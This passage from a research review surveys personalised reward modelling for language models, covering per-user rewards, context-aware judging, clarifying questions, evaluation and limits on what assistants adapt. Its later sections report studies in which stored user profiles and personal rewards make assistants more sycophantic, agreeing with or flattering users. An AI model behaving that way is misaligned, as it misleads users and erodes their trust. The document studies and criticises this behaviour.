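| P-GenRM, one rubric | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| P-GenRM, 16 rubrics and 8 similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
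| P-GenRM, 8 similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

These are real people's choices, which makes the results more informative than most simulations. A single rubric gives a modest gain of about two points on PRISM and five on Chatbot Arena, where the standard errors are also about two points. Similar users' rubrics help when P-GenRM combines them with the person's own, but are a poor substitute on their own. On PRISM, using only similar users was clearly worse than pooling everyone. Adding too many similar users also hurt, since 16 rubrics with 16 similar users scored lower than one rubric alone. A new user with almost no history may therefore gain little from joining a prototype.

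Prototypes with few examples did not have noticeably lower accuracy overall. The number of PRISM examples per prototype ranged from 18 to 930, but average accuracy was 65.2% with prototypes weighted equally and 65.3% with examples weighted equally. Accuracy for individual prototypes ranged from 58% to 75%.

VPL scored only about 58% on each dataset, below the pooled reward model, so success with simulated users doesn't guarantee success with real ones.

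### When users differ enough

The factorised methods learn the features from raters' choices, so the raters have to differ in ways that reveal those features. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) tries to state exactly how much they must differ.

Suppose there are two features, length and warmth. Half the users have weights (1, 1), so they like both, and the other half have weights (−1, −1), so they dislike both. The two groups disagree about almost everything, but their choices depend only on the sum of length and warmth. If one answer is a unit longer than another and a unit colder, both groups are indifferent between them. No number of comparisons from these users will separate the two features. Comparisons from someone with weights (1, −1), who wants long answers without warmth, would supply the missing information.

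Kang's simplest sufficient condition is that the matrix

G = average over users of w_u w_uᵀ

has full rank, which means that the users' weights extend in every direction of the feature space. For the first two groups, G has ones everywhere and a determinant of zero. If people with weights (1, −1) make up a third of the population and the other groups a third each, the determinant is 8/9, and the condition holds. Disagreement isn't strictly necessary. With a single feature, the condition holds even if everyone has a weight of +1.

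The exact condition is weaker because it covers only directions that could change some user's best answer. Confusing length with warmth, for example, does no harm if telling them apart would never change which answer is best for any user. Kang calls this condition *decision-relevant user diversity* and presents it as necessary and sufficient for efficient learning.

Efficiency here means low total regret, which is the reward users lose over all interactions by not getting their own best answer. When the condition holds, a simple learner that refits its estimates after each choice and favours whatever currently looks best keeps total regret within a fixed limit. When the condition fails, by the theorem, any learner in a broad class can have total regret that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions. The logarithm only doubles between a thousand interactions and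 a million, so the average loss per interaction can still shrink towards zero.

The claim that diversity is necessary has a weakness, because Kang's other assumptions appear to guarantee diversity already. One is that each user's best answer beats the next best by at least a fixed margin under every reward model the learner considers. Another is compactness, which roughly means that this set of models has no gaps or endless extremes. Suppose two models in the set predict almost the same choices for every user. Their scores must then be almost equal, so the margin ensures that each user's best answer is the same under both. The harmful confusion that diversity should prevent could therefore never occur, and the lower bound would apply to no cases. Kang's theorem about learning from a fixed dataset has the same assumptions and includes no diversity condition.

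The simulations aren't conclusive, because the online test used only one population of ten users, which met the condition. Real preferences may also lack a fixed margin, because many people would find two good answers almost equally useful.

The idea is more convincing for new users, whom the theorem doesn't cover because it assumes a fixed set of users. If every rater has weights (1, 1) or (−1, −1) on length and warmth, training doesn't require separate features for the two. A new user who wants long, cool answers then can't get them by answering more questions, because the shared features can't represent that preference. So a varied rater pool matters even when each user has their own reward.

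### Learning from an anonymous crowd

All the designs above require a record of which comparisons came from the same rater. This record is often missing, as in Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Barreto and colleagues point out that an arbitrary code for each rater is enough, so developers don't need names. But even a code links one person's choices into a profile, which could reveal their religion or politics if they judged answers on those subjects. Some data owners will therefore prefer to remove the codes.

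In October 2026 Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, described a method that works without them, called Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning, or P3L. The procedure is as follows:

1. Turn each option that raters compared into an embedding.
2. For each comparison, subtract the rejected option's embedding from the preferred one's.
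3. Use principal component analysis, a method for finding the directions in which data vary most, to extract a few directions from these differences. Keep each direction and its opposite.
4. Ask a new user some questions, and give more weight to the directions that predict their answers well.

In the length example, the preferred answer is one unit longer in half the comparisons and one unit shorter in the other half. The average difference is zero, so a pooled reward does not depend on length. But the differences vary widely, and P3L searches for that variation.

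This is consistent with the proof that single comparisons can't distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one. Indifferent raters would produce the same differences, so P3L would find the same direction. P3L learns only that answers differ in length, not how many people like long ones, and the new user's choices determine whether length matters to them.

Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated driving and robot control, with simulated users who each cared about one objective. For comparison, they trained a version that used rater identities to place behaviours preferred by the same person close together. The table shows how accurately each method predicted new users' choices.

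| Task | One pooled reward | P3L without identities | P3L with identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Four kitchen tasks | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

P3L without rater identities beat the pooled reward on all four tasks, though only slightly for humanoid movement. It also beat VPL, which used rater identities but was less accurate than the pooled reward on every task. Kalra and colleagues report that VPL sometimes failed because its hidden vector stopped carrying useful information about the user.

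The missing identities mattered much more for robots trained on the personal rewards. With a choice of two kitchen tasks, the robot completed the one its user wanted 83% of the time with identities and 33% without. With four tasks, the rates were 66% and 5%, even though the reward model without identities predicted 72% of a user's choices.

Chat assistants may be an easier case, because language models already provide detailed embeddings, while Kalra and colleagues had to learn theirs from limited data. Earlier work applied the same decomposition to language models, but Kalra and colleagues say it mainly tested whether the rewards predicted people's choices. Until someone tests the answers produced with these rewards on users, developers have good reason to keep an arbitrary code for each rater if they can.

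## Handling preferences that change with the occasion

A separate reward for each user still averages over that user's occasions. Suppose someone wants short answers on the 60% of occasions when they are busy and long answers on the other 40%. If the reward model's input doesn't distinguish these occasions, the user appears to have a weak preference for short answers. The fitted reward gap is log 1.5, as with the 60–40 vote for the warm answer. At λ = 0.1 the optimal policy gives short answers 98% of the time, so this user gets the wrong length on about 40% of occasions.

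Weaker optimisation wouldn't help. At λ = 1 the assistant would give short answers 60% of the time, but regardless of whether the user wanted one on that occasion, so it would be wrong 48% of the time. The user might also look careless, because if a developer repeated a comparison on a second, randomly chosen occasion, the two choices would match only 52% of the time, about as often as random clicks. A consistency check could therefore lead the developer to discard the choices of a user who knew what they wanted on every occasion.

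Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that it is normal for a person's preferences to change with the occasion. The same person may want one kind of answer when exploring a topic casually and another when making a critical decision. Personalised reward models often ignore these changes. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which proposes such a model, lists its assumption of static preferences as a limitation and notes that existing benchmarks mostly provide snapshots of each user.

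A person's underlying values may be more stable than their choices. Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, give the example of a robot working near a stove. The robot should keep away from the stove when it gets hot, even though its owner's preference for safety over efficiency hasn't changed. Their method learns a person's lasting preferences separately from how much each feature matters in a given context, so it doesn't have to relearn those preferences in each new context. Twelve people successfully taught the system their own preferences. The busy user may likewise always value both speed and detail, with speed mattering more on some days, but an assistant would still need to know which kind of day it was.

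### Reward models that take the circumstances as input

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, split the task into two steps. The system first identifies the context, then judges the answers given that context. Let D(z) be how much more one answer is worth than another in context z, and let p(z) be the probability of that context given the prompt. If D′ and p′ are the system's estimates, its error in comparing the two answers is at most

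Σ p(z) |D(z) − D′(z)| + Σ |D′(z)| |p(z) − p′(z)|

The first sum is the error in scoring answers once the context is known, and the second is the error in inferring the context. Suppose a short answer is worth two points more than a long one when the user is busy and two points less otherwise. A system that has both values exactly right but classifies a busy user as free has an error of four points, all from the second sum.

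To test the judging step, the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a dataset in which the context alone determines the better answer. Each item has one prompt, two answers and two contexts that reverse the preference. For example, one student needs an essay on pineapple pizza for a nutrition class, and another needs one for a business competition. The context is either a one-line criterion or a longer scenario. The dataset has 10,167 paired items for training and 1,000 for testing. The table shows how often each model picked the better answer.

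| Judge | No context | With criterion | With scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B reward model | 51% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on the dataset | 51% | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| People, on 100 items | – | 97% | 95% |

The fine-tuned model was trained on the same kind of synthetic items it was tested on, so its scores probably overstate its ability. On another team's dataset, where the context was a system prompt, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

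The gain was much smaller on real votes from Chatbot Arena, which come without any context. When GPT-4 guessed a context from the prompt and the two answers, the fine-tuned model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. It reached 90.9% when GPT-4 could also see which answer the voter had chosen, although the guessed context may then reveal the choice. Identifying the context therefore seems to be the harder step.

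Models can also fail to follow a context that is stated explicitly. Pitis and colleagues told the models to rate bad answers higher, so a model that followed the instruction should rarely have agreed with the Chatbot Arena voters. The original reward model still agreed with them 65% of the time, and the fine-tuned one 52%.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) later tested what happens when the relevant fact is buried among others. It gave reward models and AI judges profiles of simulated users, each with about 200 statements of values and four of style. The best model's accuracy rose from 42% without a profile to about 75% with one. Given only the relevant statements, the best models exceeded 99%, but a very high score was likely because the study included only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was perfect under those conditions. The drop to 75% is still good evidence that a long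 profile makes the relevant part hard to find. When a user's values and preferred style pointed to different answers, the models tended to follow style.

Two papers from 2026 change how reward models are trained. *Using Context Is Not Enough* argues that reward models don't learn enough from a user's past comparisons when those comparisons are only added to the prompt, and adjusts a few parameters for each user instead. *C2* trains reward models on written criteria, some helpful and some deliberately misleading. This could make a model rely less on a wrong guess about the occasion.

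### Five ways to supply the circumstances

| Method | Cost to the user | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stating them in the prompt | Typing them every time | People leave out things that matter |
| Custom instructions | Writing them once and keeping them up to date | They also apply on the wrong occasions |
| Stored memory | Less privacy, and the work of checking what is stored | It contains false or irrelevant facts, and can encourage flattery |
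| Inference from earlier conversation | Little effort, but the assistant must keep a history | It borrows a preference from a different situation |
| A clarifying question | An extra reply and a delay | It asks about the wrong thing, or makes users check the answer less carefully |

Custom instructions are text that the assistant reads before every conversation. Like ChatGPT's tone controls, they suit preferences that rarely change. But if the busy user wrote "be brief", the assistant would still be wrong 40% of the time. They could write "be brief when I'm busy", but the assistant would then have to work out when they were busy.

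Following the assistant's guesses works better than always answering briefly only if more than 60% of the guesses are right, assuming they are equally reliable on both kinds of occasion.

### Inferring the occasion from earlier conversations

*CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can learn from past conversations which preference applies in which situation. One simulated user is a researcher who wants a paper to focus on classical methods when working with Dr. Chen and on computational methods when working with Dr. Park. Each of the 756 test cases contains eight earlier conversations and a new request in which the user mentions the situation but not the preference.

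None of the ten models, all from early 2025 or before, did well. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was correct in 49% of what it inferred and found 65% of what it should have. When the researchers supplied only the relevant conversations, these figures rose to 70% and 85%. They also read 50 of DeepSeek-R1's worst inferences and found that 86% used a preference from the wrong situation. Summarising each conversation first, as some memory features do, helped weak models but barely helped strong ones.

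These users were simulated, and real conversations are messier. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) had models extract lasting facts about people from real chat logs, then asked hired annotators to check them. Overgeneralisation was the most common problem, accounting for 54% of the facts that annotators doubted. For example, a model inferred from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, the model mistook the content of a task for information about the user, such as five years of marketing experience taken from a fictional cover letter.

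Models also judged 20–40% more facts relevant to a new request than people did. Even with relevant facts supplied, annotators found the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases. The annotators weren't the users, so they may have missed some benefits.

Some of these errors are easy to fix. The researchers trained a small classifier to flag unsupported facts and had the model revise them. In a test on 250 facts, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to over 90%, though a true fact may still not apply on a given day.

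### Stored profiles and agreement

A profile can also change how readily an assistant agrees with its user. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between GPT 4.1 Mini and 38 students at US colleges, who sent an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

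Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile drawn from that history. The table shows the estimated changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with conversations | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
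| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The profile contained less information than the conversations but had a larger effect on three of the models. One likely reason is that the researchers paired the profile with an instruction to personalise the answer, and they suggest that such instructions may matter more than the information. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and nine for Gemini, so some of the effect doesn't depend on information about the user. GPT 5.1's results show that the problem isn't inevitable.

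The researchers separately asked students to rate, on a four-point scale, how much political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini mirrored their views. The students didn't know which explanations used their conversations. Adding the conversations made no significant difference overall. Mirroring increased only when the model could infer the student's politics. When the inference was very accurate, the increase was a quarter to half a point. Deleting political details from an assistant's memory might therefore reduce mirroring, but it probably wouldn't stop the assistant from siding with users in personal disputes.

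The sample was small and included only students, and the researchers built the profiles themselves because they couldn't test commercial memory features directly. Still, the result matters for the panicking speaker. A stored note that they like encouragement could help the evening before the talk but do harm when they ask whether the third slide makes sense.

### Training an assistant to ask

An assistant that doesn't know the occasion can ask. Ordinary preference data may discourage this, because a rater who sees a question beside a complete answer has to judge the question before it has led to anything. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, delay the judgment by one exchange:

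1. The assistant produces several candidate replies, including questions and direct answers.
2. Users who mean different things by the same request reply to each question.
3. The assistant answers each user.
4. Each candidate's score is the share of users who end up with the answer they expected. A direct answer wins a tie.

For the user who is sometimes busy, a short answer is right on 60 of 100 occasions, while asking first could lead to the right answer on all 100. Training would therefore favour asking. But this rule gives almost no weight to the user's time. Even if a short answer were right on 99 occasions, asking would still score higher.

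The researchers tested the method on factual questions, many of them ambiguous, and used language models to simulate the users. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, which are higher when a model finds more of the expected answers and gives fewer wrong ones.

| Model | Answers directly | Always asks, standard reward model | Always asks, judged on later turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
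| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Judging on later turns consistently raised scores by about four to six points. Some of this gain may not come from resolving ambiguity, because scores also rose on unambiguous questions. The simulated users knew the expected answer, and their replies may have included hints even though the researchers discarded any that contained the answer itself.

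The models were better at learning what to ask than when to ask. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so about 60% of the time and scored only 24 to 29. Llama 2's decisions about whether to ask matched people's labels of which questions were ambiguous 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random decisions.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that estimates whether a question would improve the result enough to justify asking it. On one benchmark, the method satisfied 56–59% of preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to clarify, and asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could correct the assistant afterwards, the method often estimated no benefit from asking first. For the busy user, for example, asking every time adds one reply per request, while answering briefly and waiting for a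 complaint adds one on only 40% of occasions. Asking first makes more sense when a wrong answer is expensive, such as when the assistant is about to book a flight. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) adds that an assistant must also find the useful question, use the reply and know when to stop.

In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to ask useful questions. They took detailed descriptions of images, hid some of the details and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. They then asked 76 people to describe a picture so that the assistant could recreate it. People answered an average of 2.8 questions per picture with the trained assistant and 4.9 with the untrained one, and the trained assistant's pictures were closer to the original. The rounds were also shorter, although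 each question and answer was longer.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation alone, because real people wrote the requests and decided when to stop. But these people had a fixed picture to match, whereas someone asking for advice may not yet know what they want.

Questions can have a less visible drawback. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people prepared recommendations for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement, for example by scheduling an installation after the deadline.

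| Measure | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

The questions helped in part, because people who answered them got recommendations that matched their stated preferences, while the others got options chosen at random. But the people who answered also missed more of the errors close to what the assistant had asked about, pointing out 23% of them compared with 37% of errors elsewhere. A developer who counted ratings would see only the benefit, because these people were more satisfied. An assistant that asks about a preference should therefore also check its answer against the user's other requirements.

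### Preferences that users can't state in advance

All these methods work best when users can say what they want. In the study by Pranav M R and colleagues, participants had the picture in front of them but still left out details that the assistant later recovered by asking questions. Preferences about tone or structure are even harder to describe, because there is no picture to check. Users' descriptions of their own preferences may also add little. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who developed the P-GenRM reward model, found that an AI judge predicted users' choices 62.4% of the time without any information about them and 63.6% when users supplied their own scoring criteria.

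People often discover such preferences by reacting to an answer. The simulated users in *CUPID* reveal theirs by criticising one draft after another. One preference is for instructions broken into numbered micro-steps, with a check after each major section. People would rarely think to write that in their custom instructions, but they might notice if the checks were missing.

A choice between two answers conveys at most one bit of information, so ten choices can distinguish at most 1,024 different tastes. An edit can convey more. Suppose the panicking speaker receives five paragraphs, deletes the opening sympathy and keeps the four paragraphs of advice. If they had only chosen a shorter answer over this one, they might have wanted less advice, less sympathy or just fewer words. The edit rules out less advice and makes less sympathy a much more likely explanation than fewer words.

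Written comments can also show whether someone is expressing a preference or complaining about an error. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, participants could mark a paragraph for change because it broke a requirement or because they would have liked another option. The mark was the same in both cases, so the researchers had to read the written requests to tell which reason applied.

Edits and comments take more effort than a click, so a developer will get fewer of them, probably from people who care more than most. They also don't always reveal the occasion. The speaker may have deleted the sympathy because they dislike it, or because the talk was ten minutes away. If the assistant stores the edit as a lasting preference, it will leave out the sympathy next time, even if the speaker asks for help the evening before a talk. It should store the circumstances with the edit when they are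 available, and otherwise treat the edit as evidence about one occasion.

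## Testing a personalised assistant and limiting what it adapts

A personalised reward may predict a user's choices well without leading to better answers. It may also favour behaviour the assistant should avoid, such as flattery. Developers therefore need to test what personalisation does for each user and decide which of the assistant's traits may adapt.

### What a valid test needs

The simplest test is to set aside some of a person's choices, fit the personal reward to the rest, and count how many of the held-out choices it predicts. All the choices have to come from that person, because if a language model or another rater stands in, the test only measures how well two guesses about the user agree. Such substitutes are common. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) surveyed 31 papers on personalisation from one 2025 conference and found that 14 relied mainly on synthetic data.

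It helps to compare the result with the accuracy of a pooled model trained on the same data, because extra training can improve an assistant for everyone. It also helps to know how consistent the person is. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the person's consistency the room for personalisation. However, a model's accuracy can slightly exceed the person's consistency. Someone who picks their favourite 90% of the time will make the same choice twice only 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favourite will be right 90% of the time. If a pooled model already predicts 85% of that person's choices, personalisation can add at most five percentage points.

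The developer should also report results for the worst-served users. Suppose personalisation raises accuracy from 70% to 76% for 90 users and lowers it from 60% to 40% for 10 others. Average accuracy across all 100 users still rises, from 69% to 72.4%.

Finally, users should compare answers the personalised assistant has written with answers from the pooled one, without knowing which is which.

### Predicting individual choices

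Dong and colleagues compared eight methods on three datasets. One contains five annotators' real judgments of Reddit summaries. The other two are synthetic, and one of them consists almost entirely of pairs on which the simulated users disagree.

Training a separate reward model for each person worked well. Only one method beat it on every dataset, by up to 6%. Like P-RLHF, that method gives each user a learned embedding. Where users disagreed most, the gap between the best and worst methods reached 36%. On the summaries, nearly all methods did about equally well, because the majority vote already matched each annotator 81–87% of the time.

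Separate models did well partly because the datasets contain thousands of choices per user, far more than an ordinary user would make. For new users with only 30 to 300 choices, the best method trained the model to adapt to different people. Giving a new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was barely better than using the pooled model.

The researchers also took a reward model that was already good at recognising safe and well-reasoned answers and trained it further on one person's choices. Its accuracy on standard safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20% with the two synthetic datasets but stayed about the same with the summaries. The loss may come from further training on narrow, artificial data rather than from personalisation itself. A developer could check this by training the same model on everyone's choices from those datasets and repeating the tests.

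*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise which of two good answers a particular user would want. It used 2,830 questions, each linked to the user's earlier questions and to a rubric of what that user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that followed the rubric and one that avoided it. The most accurate judge, also Gemini 3 Flash, picked the rubric-following answer at most 75.9% of the time, but 98–99% of the time when the researchers gave it the rubric.

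In the main test, the models had no information about the user and could only choose what people in general would probably want, so this result doesn't show that they failed to personalise. The answers also differed slightly in quality, with annotators rating those that followed the rubric about 4.9 out of five for helpfulness and the others about 4.4.

Adding the user's earlier questions to the prompt made general-purpose reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded its original level, when another model first turned those questions into a predicted rubric. The questions therefore contain useful information, but the reward models couldn't extract it on their own.

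### Whether better rewards give better answers

A developer can keep one assistant for everyone and steer it with each user's personal reward. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, studied one way to do this, called reward-guided decoding. At each step, the assistant takes its most likely next words or word pieces, adds the user's reward to each one's score, and picks the highest total. One difficulty is that the reward model learned from complete answers but has to score unfinished ones.

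As a test, the researchers had models write titles for scientific papers from their abstracts, and measured how many words each title shared with the author's own. The table shows results for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Choices predicted | Word overlap with the real title |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | 45.5 |
| *LoRe*, a personalised reward | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| One pooled reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
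| Relevant examples in the prompt | – | 48.9 |

A gap of almost 20 points in predictive accuracy made no difference to the titles. The pooled reward model scored the titles it had guided above the unguided ones 99.9% of the time, so a developer who used it to evaluate the results would have seen almost complete success. Putting examples in the prompt worked best for models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, but the smallest model did better with reward guidance.

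Titles are a narrow test of personal taste. The rejected title in each training pair came from someone else's paper on a similar subject, so a reward model could do well by matching titles to abstracts without learning anyone's style. An author might like a title that shares few words with the one they wrote. The study also covers only one way of using a reward. Choosing the best of several finished answers avoids the problem of scoring unfinished ones.

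Rezk and colleagues' results on PRISM are harder to dismiss because real people made the choices. The pooled reward model predicted 77.9% of new users' choices, while the personalised models predicted between 52.8% and 74.3%. They also report that the code released with *LoRe* did not reproduce its claimed advantage over a pooled model.

Ma and colleagues are more favourable about their own benchmark, concluding that accuracy on it predicts which reward model leads to better answers. They tested six reward models by using each to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small assistant. But the rank correlations were only 0.26 and 0.37, and chance often produces values that high with only six models. The most accurate reward model came first in both tests, and the least accurate came second.

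Developers could instead train a reward model on people's ratings of personalised answers. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang and colleagues tried this with several small models, whose scores reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. The three annotators' ratings correlated with one another at 0.325, so the reward models predicted an annotator's ratings about as well as another annotator's ratings did. The annotators were rating answers on behalf of other people, which may explain why they agreed so little.

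Existing language models weren't reliable judges of personalisation either. They gave personalised answers higher ratings than people did. Several open models favoured answers that mentioned a fact about the user, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", but these mentions made almost no difference to people's ratings.

### Asking the original raters

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *PRISM-X*. They invited PRISM participants back two years after they had rated answers. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, talked to four assistants without knowing which was which. All four used Llama models, mostly with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained one on everyone's PRISM ratings and another with P-RLHF, which gave it an embedding for each participant. The third had no further training, and the fourth had a description of the participant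 in its prompt.

| Assistant | Favourite after one answer | Rating compared with no further training (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| No further training | 22.0% | – |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Most of the improvement came from training on a varied group of raters, and adapting to the individual added about 1.5 points out of 100. After longer conversations, participants ranked the two trained assistants first about equally often. Some of the gain that Shenfeld and colleagues found with volunteers may likewise have come from changes that most people would like.

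The small benefit may partly reflect how little data there was on each person. Kirk and colleagues also suggest that participants may have returned to similar topics, so pooled training could learn what suits the people who raise those topics. The result for descriptions in the prompt probably doesn't apply to leading models, which follow instructions better. The assistant given those descriptions also wrote the shortest answers, and participants tended to prefer longer ones.

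The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. When it ranked the real conversations, its order of the assistants broadly matched the participants' order, but it put pooled training slightly ahead of personalised training. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help a developer find large differences between assistants, but they are a poor guide to whether an assistant suits a particular person.

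### Users with rare preferences

Personalisation should help most when someone's tastes are unusual, but methods that share features between users may learn those tastes badly. In one of Dong and colleagues' synthetic datasets, a majority vote matched one user's preferences on only a third of the pairs. A separate reward model for that user captured those preferences, but the method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly.

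Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same pattern in three personalised methods. They explain that common preferences supply more training examples, and more consistent ones, so those preferences dominate what the model learns. Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train a personalised reward model on everyone's choices.
2. Train copies of it further on each minority group's choices, which produces a specialist for each group.
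3. Start the final model as a copy of one specialist and train it on everyone. For each comparison, it learns from the rater's choice and from the score gap given by the model for that rater's group.

The developer needs to know users' groups only during training. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the choices of minority and majority users. Personal-LLM is one of the synthetic datasets Dong and colleagues used. In DSP, the researchers assigned users to five types of preference and made three of the types rare.

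| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| P-RLHF, minority choices weighted more | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

VPL, which infers a user's tastes from a few choices, was less accurate for the minority than the pooled model. P-RLHF helped the minority a great deal but left a gap. PAFO narrowed the gap while keeping majority accuracy at least as high as P-RLHF's. The third step matters because a specialist model alone serves other users badly. On DSP, specialist training raised minority accuracy to 82.7% but cut majority accuracy to 49.4%.

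PAFO's advantage over simply giving minority choices more weight is less certain. The Personal-LLM percentages are consistent with about 300 minority comparisons, which would make PAFO's lead there five correct predictions. The table also combines several minority types, so one could have lost accuracy while the others gained. Zhao and colleagues measured only predictive accuracy, so users with rare preferences still have to judge whether the answers are better.

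### Which traits may adapt

In a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Gârbacea argues for *bounded personalisation*, in which an assistant adapts to each user within limits that apply to everyone.

| Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|
| Adapt freely | Tone, length, format and level of expertise |
| Adapt with safeguards | Value-laden or sensitive topics, emotional conversations, vulnerable users |
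| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, refusal to produce content that harms others |

What an assistant should adapt depends mainly on who bears the effects. Tone mostly affects the user, so the user should choose it, but false or harmful content can affect other people. For the middle group, Gârbacea wants users to be able to see, correct and delete what the assistant has learned about them. An assistant could then be warm or blunt with the panicking speaker, but either version should say that a confusing slide is confusing if the speaker asks about it.

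A developer can build in such limits by choosing the answer with the highest personal reward among those that pass a common set of checks. This is safer than subtracting a penalty, which a strong personal preference can outweigh. For example, if a user's personal reward for a flattering falsehood is three points higher than for a candid reply, the falsehood still scores higher after a two-point penalty for inaccuracy. Excluding inaccurate answers prevents this, however strongly the user prefers them. The checks should be separate from the personal reward model, because Dong and colleagues found that training on one person's choices can weaken a reward model's judgment of safety.

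It isn't always clear which traits an assistant can safely adapt. A user who likes short answers might get one that leaves out a warning about a medicine. Advice about a relationship also affects the other person, even when the conversation is private. And training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues noted. A developer should therefore ask the assistant the same factual and safety questions under many different user profiles and check that the substance of the answers doesn't change.

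Gârbacea also argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. *PAFO* shows that this doesn't always happen, since VPL made predictions worse for both groups. One objection is that pooled assistants already serve most people well enough. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have nothing to compare them with. Participants in *PRISM-X* could compare the two, and on average they only slightly preferred the personalised assistant. That is a reason not to overstate the benefits so far, although an average can't show how much people with unusual tastes gained.

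### Privacy, flattery and isolation

Gârbacea points out that a system may be able to infer someone's politics, health or finances from a profile of apparently harmless preferences about style and subject matter. In *PRISM-X*, participants found it more acceptable for a system to use ratings or stated preferences (an average score of 74 out of 100) than to infer preferences from sources such as demographics, chat history or psychological traits (53). Learning from choices that users make for this purpose is therefore easier to defend than searching their conversations, but the developer should still let users delete the resulting profile.

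The worry about flattery has experimental support. An AI judge scored the two trained *PRISM-X* assistants 0.5 points higher for sycophancy than the other two, on a ten-point scale. Participants gave more sycophantic conversations higher ratings, even after the researchers allowed for length and other traits. Pooled training used the same kind of ratings, so personalisation isn't the only cause. But with a personal reward, an assistant could learn to give the most flattery to the people who reward it most, so how readily it agrees with users about facts should be one of the fixed traits.

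Testing for sycophancy with simulated users may also mislead a developer. In real conversations, when a person became more sycophantic, the assistant tended to become more sycophantic in its next reply, but with simulated users it became less so.

It is harder to measure whether a personalised assistant isolates its users. Gârbacea warns that an assistant that learns someone's opinions may keep confirming them, and that people may then lose the common information they need for public debate. Assistants trained on pooled preferences carry the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites a study in which essays that stayed neutral on a contested question became nearly 70% more common after extensive use of language models.

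*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writing style. In this model, if every language model learns only from the whole population's writing, they all end up with the same style. If each also learns from its own user, different styles can survive, but each user's language model then reflects that user's habits back to them. These results may not apply to opinions.

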